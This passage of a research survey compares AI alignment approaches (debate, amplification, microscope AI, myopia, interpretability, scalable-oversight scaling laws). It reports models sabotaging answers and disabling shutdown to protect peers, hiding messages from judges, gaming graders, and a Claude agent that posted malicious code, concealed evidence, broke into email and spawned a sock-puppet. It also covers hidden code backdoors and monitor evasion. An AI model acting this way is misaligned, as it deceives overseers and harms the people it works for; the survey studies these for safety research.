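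Copies of a model might cooperate in a debate without arranging it in advance. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by introducing errors into their answers or disabling a shutdown process, though nobody had given them that goal. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models may be copying human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency could make a debater reluctant to expose its opponent.

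Models can also communicate secretly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which language models hid messages in innocent-looking text even after instructions not to. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows mathematically how a debater could do this while giving correct answers. In the protocol it studies, a debater estimates many probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can shift each estimate slightly up or down without losing. Each shift reveals very little, but the information adds up over the rounds. The paper's remedy is to check for errors that persist in one direction across several rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

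The judge could also be part of the problem. It would usually be a model trained to imitate human judges, and Buhl and colleagues warn that it might misrepresent the humans' views to help the debaters. They still see an advantage in debate, because developers only have to show that the debaters aren't passing up reward, without defining scheming or finding it inside the network. Whether debaters are passing up reward is a clearer question, though nobody can yet answer it reliably.

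### One bad copy in amplification

In amplification, a model with its own goal can corrupt its successors. If the round-five model slants its answers to the subquestions, the round-six model learns to give the slanted result. The person also relies on copies of the round-five model to inspect the round-six model, so the slanted model helps decide whether its successor is safe.

Even a small risk in each round adds up. If each round of distillation independently has a 1% chance of producing such a goal, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 rounds is 63%. An inspection that catches nine cases out of ten would reduce this to about 10%.

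Under microscope AI, a similar goal would do much less harm, because nobody carries out the model's plans and people can test what they learn from the model before they use that knowledge.

### Rewarding only the current answer

One proposed remedy is myopia. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences. A myopic model would have no reason to behave well now to achieve a goal later. Hubinger hopes that checking for myopia will be easier than checking for deception, since a deceptive model may hide its reasoning.

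Researchers usually propose to produce myopic models by rewarding each action as soon as the model takes it, based on whether the supervisor approves. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has objected that short-sighted rewards need not produce short-sighted thinking. Suppose a supervisor gives a building robot 9 points for laying foundations, because the finished house will be worth 10 and each step of delay costs a tenth. For any such scheme, there is an ordinary reward that favours the same actions:

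R = M − γM′

M is the approval for the current action, M′ is the highest approval available at the next step, and γ is the discount for delay. For the foundations, R = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The robot would therefore learn the same behaviour if it earned 0 points for the foundations and 10 for the house, and planning ahead would help it equally in both cases.

Ngo also thinks myopic training requires too much of supervisors. Developers only need to know who won to train a Go program in the ordinary way, but to approve or reject each move immediately, they would need to understand the game better than the program does.

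He also doesn't think that it prevents manipulation. A model might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going. A prediction detailed enough to show that the novel will sell may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to work on the supervisor, who would then reward the plan.

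Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, but still defended myopic training. If developers reward a robot for every berry it collects, seizing the world's farmland might earn the most reward. A supervisor who saw the robot start to do this would disapprove, so mistakes in approval are less likely to encourage a disaster than mistakes in reward. Shah also expected amplification to make the supervisor more capable than the model in training, which would answer the complaint about Go.

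Hubinger replied that the argument about manipulation does not apply when a model imitates an amplified team, because nobody judges the consequences of its answers, and training only compares them with the team's. Ngo accepted this, but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods. Myopia therefore looks most promising for the imitation version of amplification and for LawZero's predictor, whose training also ignores consequences. In debate, the models are not rewarded for effects on the outside world, but planning several statements ahead still helps them win.

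### Oversight and imagined inputs

Developers could also look for bad goals throughout training, because a model that has already become deceptive may start hiding the evidence. Late checks can also miss serious problems. For example, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents, and it has since added tests aimed at those behaviours.

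In adversarial training, developers try to draw out bad behaviour and correct it. For the program in the maze, they would add blue doors and red furniture. This gets harder as the intended goal becomes more complicated. If describing the goal takes 20 bits, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and the developers may need situations that rule out every wrong goal among them. The method may also fail against a model that seeks its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model gives the right answer whenever it correctly predicts the grader, so there is nothing for training to penalise.

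Testers can't stage every situation in which a model might misbehave. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody can put in a prompt. In relaxed adversarial training, an overseer examines the model and estimates how likely it is to do something catastrophic, including on inputs the overseer can imagine but not produce. Training then lowers that estimate. Hubinger prefers this to occasional inspections because it could steer the model away from deception before it starts. But training might also lower the estimate by making the model harder to interpret.

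Hubinger also considers letting debaters inspect each other's activity and win by revealing deception. The debaters would need examples of deception to learn from, so developers might have to create deceptive models first. A debater defending the weaker answer makes arguments it doesn't believe, and an inspector would have to distinguish this from dangerous deception.

Continuing to train a model during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would also help, because there would be no period after training when the model could safely stop pretending. But this training corrects the model only after it has acted.

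### What each approach restricts

| Approach | What the system is | How developers train it | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | No internal search, if the tools can detect it | To predict data | They read it and never let it act |
| Debate | No restriction | To beat an opponent | They can take only its answers, but don't have to |
| Amplification | No restriction without a further check, such as one for myopia | To imitate a team | They can take only its answers, but don't have to |
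| Disinterested predictor | No preference about outcomes, if training works as intended | Without feedback from consequences | They receive probabilities, which other software may act on |

Only microscope AI and the disinterested predictor are meant to restrict what the system is rather than how it is used, and neither can yet guarantee it. Microscope AI needs tools that can distinguish planning from prediction, and the disinterested predictor needs LawZero's argument about training to hold for real networks. Restrictions on use are much easier to verify, since anyone can check whether a model has internet access. They are also the easiest to remove, and removing them requires no retraining.

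## Assumptions and feasibility compared

Each approach is reliable only if the AI and its supervisor meet certain conditions. The table lists those conditions, what each approach adds to the cost of building or using an AI, and the best evidence for it.

| Approach | Kind of AI | What the supervisor must do | Assumption most likely to fail | Added cost | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
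| Microscope AI | A predictor that does no planning of its own | Understand what the network has learned, and test it | The network has learned something true that people can understand | Experts' time | A new signal for Alzheimer's disease, tested on 25 people |
| Interpretability as a check | Any model, including an agent | Recognise signs of trouble and investigate them | The tools would reveal a hidden goal if there were one | From one small calculation per layer to about 500 tokens per activation | Faulty training data, which researchers traced and confirmed |
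| Debate | Any model trained to win | Check the point in dispute | The opponent can find the flaw, and the judge can tell it from an invented one | A critic and a judge for every training answer | More accurate answers in mathematics, and less reward hacking |
| Amplification | An imitator of a person helped by copies | Split questions and combine answers | Hard questions divide into parts that make sense separately | About twice the computation per question in the 2018 test, plus people's examples | Five kinds of puzzle, with a program in place of the person |
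| Disinterested predictor | A system with no preference between outcomes | Ask precise questions and set limits on risk | The predictor is accurate about rare dangers | Rewritten training data and a newly trained network | A theorem whose main quantities nobody can measure directly |

The approaches are hard to rank because the evidence in the last column comes from such different kinds of test. Debate is the only approach that researchers have compared directly with ordinary training of a large language model, and they used problems with known answers.

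### Hubinger's four criteria

In 2020 Hubinger judged 11 proposals by four criteria. Two concern safety, namely outer alignment (whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective) and inner alignment (whether the trained model does pursue it). The other two concern feasibility. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method that triples the cost of training might fail on training competitiveness, while a cheap system that answers only chemistry questions would probably fail on performance. Hubinger wanted proposals to do well on both safety and feasibility, because not building advanced AI would also be safe but would provide none of its benefits.

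On outer alignment, Hubinger thought the argument was clearest for the version of amplification in which the model imitates the team, because in the limit people would do all the thinking, and developers can choose and instruct those people. He thought it would be much harder to guarantee anything about a model that seeks the team's approval, because it might game that approval. Whether honesty wins debates was "a very open question", since a true position may have more parts to defend than a false one. Microscope AI probably failed on outer alignment, because Christiano had argued that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive planning. Hubinger added that real predictors, with limited computing power, might still be fine.

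Inner alignment depended almost entirely on interpretability tools. Hubinger thought inspecting an agent after training could plausibly catch a goal that only roughly matched the intended one, but probably not a model actively trying to fool the tools.

In "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", Evan Hubinger expected the powerful predictors needed for microscope AI to be affordable to train, given the success of GPT-2, but didn't know how much it would cost to interpret them. He compared debate to the self-play that had mastered Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, except that relying on human judges would make training data scarce. He thought debate had the best theoretical case for performing well, and he had the most doubt about microscope AI's performance.

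Some of these assessments now look weaker. The case for debate's performance rested on the NEXP result for computationally unlimited debaters. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which made that result much less relevant to real debaters. The shortage of human verdicts has also proved a smaller obstacle than the quality of the judge. Developers can use a model as the judge, as Hubinger suggested, but trained critics learn to fool it.

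Hubinger also suggested that microscope AI might be enough for AI research, but this now looks doubtful. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes automating AI research as a major goal for Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

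The audits of 2026 showed that Hubinger's doubts about inspecting finished models have held up better. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in 2025 before the following year's incidents, he nevertheless called most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned", though with some issues.

### A space of combinable parts

Richard Ngo was puzzled by the choice of 11 proposals, because recombining their parts could produce many more. Rohin Shah had noticed that seven of the 11 pair a way of producing a good training signal (debate, amplification or a related method called recursive reward modelling) with a way of catching bad behaviour (interpretability, relaxed adversarial training or occasional inspection by a capable overseer). These methods alone can be paired in nine ways.

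Ngo went further and described the training signals themselves as variants of amplification. Each starts with a team consisting of a person and the current model, and trains the next model to do one of four things:

- imitate the team's answers (imitative amplification)
- win the team's approval (approval-based amplification)
- earn a reward that the team defines (recursive reward modelling)
- beat the team in a debate (debate)

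One reader objected that in the original form of debate, the model argues against a copy of itself and an unaided person judges. Ngo replied that the judge and one debater can together count as a team that looks for flaws in the other debater's answer.

He proposed comparing methods by how much they depend on six things: human supervision, a fixed structure such as a tree of helpers, competition between models, language, interpretability, and the training environment. Imitation requires the most from supervisors, because they have to identify a good action at every step. With approval-based training they only have to recognise a good action, and with ordinary reinforcement learning they only have to recognise a good result. Microscope AI requires a very detailed understanding of a network, but perhaps only once, whereas adversarial training requires interpretability tools that work repeatedly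 while the network is changing.

Ngo also distrusted overall estimates of whether a proposal would work. He preferred to ask how much it would help under particular assumptions about future AI, and how likely those assumptions were. Microscope AI, for instance, would help a great deal if most of AI's value came from prediction, but much less if it came from agents.

### Safe methods that arrive late or cost too much

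In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the choice of starting point creates a problem for debate, amplification and similar methods. He assumes that the most capable AI will need the best algorithms, the best training objectives and the best data or environments together. Developers who want a safe debater then have two options:

1. They can train a new network from scratch to debate. This gives up the best objectives and data, so the debater will be much less capable than its competitors.
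2. They can take the most capable system available and retrain it to debate. If that system is already an agent with the wrong goals, it may pretend to cooperate, and retraining has to change goals that it is motivated to protect.

Kokotajlo also distinguished between a safe method that matches its rivals on time but at a much higher price, and one that matches them at the same price but much later. Kokotajlo was more worried about delay. If a safe system costs ten times as much, a government could in principle pay the difference, but money doesn't help if the system arrives two years late, and in the meantime the only powerful systems available are unsafe.

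One reply was that the dilemma disappears if predicting text can produce a highly capable system, because then the best starting point may not be an agent. Kokotajlo accepted this but doubted that prediction would reliably produce non-agents. Another suggestion was to train an agent and a question-answerer side by side, so that the question-answerer always has the information the agent has. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would have played as well if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The reply was that it probably would, since the program only has to report information it already has.

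The writer of a later comment in the same discussion concedes that pretrained language models turned out to be less agentic than feared. This weakens the dilemma for models that have only been pretrained. However, developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and in the o3 experiment this made the model pursue its grader's approval more strongly. LawZero has chosen the first option and plans to start from a random network, so it has to show that its predictor can keep up. Kenton and colleagues chose the second when they used debate to train an existing Gemini model.

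### One program, five ways to check it

Suppose an AI has written a 200,000-line payment program for a bank. The program should refuse any transfer above an account's limit, but one line skips this check if the payment reference is a particular code of 12 capital letters and digits. Random testing won't find the code, because there are 36¹² possibilities, or about 4.7 billion billion, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all.

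To use microscope AI, people would train a separate model to predict which lines of code later needed security fixes. In that model they might find a feature that activates strongly wherever a program compares its input with a fixed piece of text just before a security check. Ordinary search software could then list every match in the bank's program for programmers to test. A false lead would waste an hour of a programmer's time. But the search would miss a passcode that the program assembles from several harmless-looking numbers, unless the model had also learned to recognise passcodes built that way.

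An interpretability check would examine the AI's internal activity while it wrote the program. If a translation of that activity mentioned hiding a condition from reviewers, investigators would know where to look. But at ten tokens per line, the program is 2 million tokens long, and a natural language autoencoder would produce about a billion tokens to translate the AI's activity over the whole program. Investigators would have to sample, and might skip the line with the flaw. They would also find nothing suspicious if the flaw were an honest mistake, because the AI would not know about it.

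In a debate, Alice says that the program is safe, and Bob replies with a code that lets an excessive transfer through. The judge can check this by entering the code in a test copy of the program, without having to understand the program or trust Bob. Judging is much harder when Bob has no working example, because he may correctly suspect that dozens of functions interact badly, or he may be inventing a fault to win. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' critiques helped people find flaws in code written by models, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. If Bob raises no objection, the judge learns only that he either found nothing or kept quiet. He might keep quiet if he and Alice are copies of the AI that planted the flaw.

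With amplification, a person could divide the program into 500 pieces of 400 lines and give each to a different copy of the model. A copy that receives the whole condition would probably detect it. But one piece might mark certain payments as "already checked", a common way to avoid repeating work, while another skips the limit for payments with that mark. Each copy could then honestly report that its piece looks fine. To find the problem, someone has to ask how the pieces work together, and 500 pieces form 124,750 pairs.

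The bank could ask a disinterested predictor how likely it is that some payment reference gets around the limit. If a comment in the code says that all limits are enforced, the predictor would treat it only as a record that the author wrote it. If the answer is 4% and the bank accepts at most a 1% risk, it delays the release. But the predictor could honestly answer 0.5% because its generator never suggested the right kind of flaw. The bank could not tell from the number alone whether the search was thorough.

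A machine-checked proof would let the bank accept the program without trusting the AI that wrote it. The AI would have to prove that every transfer the program approves is within the limit, whatever the account, amount or reference. This is false for the flawed program, so a sound proof checker would reject any attempted proof.

The bank still has to trust the checker and, above all, choose the right statement to prove. If the theorem covers only the limit in force at the moment of transfer, the AI could hide a way to raise the limit first. Proofs have also taken a lot of work to write. A sponsor's message published with *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) quotes an executive at the trading firm Jane Street, who thinks coding agents have made such methods both easier to apply and more important. The claim is plausible, even though it comes from an advertisement, because an agent can write a long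 proof and the checker can verify all of it. Proofs offer little help with questions that nobody can state formally, such as whether a research plan is wise.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a supervisor's chances depend on the difference in ability between it and the model it oversees. They call the supervisor the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. Language models played both roles in four games:

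- **Mafia:** Five villagers, the Guards, try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** A judge, the Guard, hears two Houdinis argue for opposite answers.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a fault in a short program, and the Guard reviews the code without its comments.
- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model tells the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

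The researchers gave each model Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, for its skill in each role. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then related these scores to general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

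"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The method works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a Guard (the overseer) scores 400 points higher than an equally able Houdini (the model being overseen), and both scores rise by one point for each point of general ability. If the Houdini's general ability is 400 points above the Guard's, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises the chance of success at each step to 76%, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate drops to 56% because there are more chances to fail. If the Houdini is 800 points ahead, even the best plan, which has four steps, works only 33% of the time.

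If Guards have no such advantage, extra steps lower the success rate. With equal scores at equal ability and a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

From the lines they fitted to their data, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate of the best plan at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
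| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

All four rates fall as the gap grows. Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. More encouragingly for debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while the debaters' scores in the main test hardly changed with ability.

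Backdoor Code is the game closest to the bank's problem. Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, which is a bad sign for oversight of stronger models. But the more capable Houdinis were just more likely to write a fault that worked, meaning the program still passed its original tests but failed on an input the Houdini had chosen. They were no better at disguising the fault. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely half their games against the weakest Guards. The programs were short and the faults were often obvious to people, so the game provides little evidence about a flaw spread across 200,000 lines.

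The percentages are poor forecasts for the models of 2026. The researchers tested older models, told them to deceive instead of training them to, and used results from one-step games to calculate results for several steps, assuming that the steps don't affect each other. Still, their calculation shows why a high success rate may not be enough. If a company had to pass such a test every month and one failure meant losing control for good, a 90% success rate would give it an even chance of lasting about six and a half months.

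### Combining the approaches

In Hubinger's version of debate, the debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other and inspect their internal activity. This could help Bob when he suspects a flaw in the bank's program but has no working example. He could question a copy of Alice from two turns earlier, before she knew which function he would attack, and the judge could compare the copy's answers with hers. He could also show the judge signs in her internal activity that she knew about the hidden condition. A judge with the same tools might check whether Bob believed his accusation.

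In amplification, the team inspects each new model. One reader of Hubinger's proposals worried that this could spread deception from the new model to the older model asked to examine it. If the new model realised that its goals differed from people's and decided to hide this, the older model might come to the same realisation and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and said the overseer would have to recognise models that would become deceptive if they thought about it.

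Another of Hubinger's combinations uses an agent only during training. The agent learns a task by trial and error, while a second model learns to give a person all the information needed to predict what the agent will do. Developers then discard the agent and keep the second model. This partly answers the objection that passive systems can't learn by acting, because the second model learns from the agent's actions. But the agent could still do harm before developers discard it, or choose its actions to influence what the second model learns.

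Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a debate and an interpretability tool each miss 30% of serious flaws, and their failures are independent, only 9% of those flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 30% get past both. A proof checker or a test run shares few weaknesses with a language model, so adding one may help more than adding another copy of the model.

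### What laboratories and institutes use

Of these approaches, interpretability has the clearest role in a leading company's routine work, because Anthropic's production monitors build on it. Google DeepMind's debate training is still experimental, and no leading company has been documented using scalable oversight in production.

A company could start with a single critique of each answer instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest first testing whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

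Public bodies have so far supported these methods mainly through research agendas, such as the Singapore Consensus, and tests of companies' models, such as those by Britain's AI Security Institute. Iterated amplification is now mostly used only in part, for example in models that call copies of themselves.

Companies still rely heavily on training that rewards high scores. Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gave public lectures with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto in November 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports their warning that RLHF is a temporary fix, because it rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

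Christiano's example came from a test by the AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The case shows how far an agent may go to complete a task, but it doesn't show which part of the agent's training was responsible.

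Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people cannot stop them. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This estimate is one expert's judgment, not a measurement. He hopes governments will slow development down.

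According to Patel's summary of an interview with Christiano, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Irving, his co-author on the debate paper, may be more hopeful. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align such systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

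Christiano hopes, in Patel's summary, that AI systems will work out how to align their successors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. AIs doing this research are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, and may propose solutions that rest on arguments people cannot evaluate. Because they share weights, data and training, they may also make the same mistakes as each other more often than human researchers would. The paper identifies scalable oversight and generalisation as the two leading candidates for training AI to do this research reliably. In generalisation, a model applies what it learned on tasks people can check to tasks they cannot.
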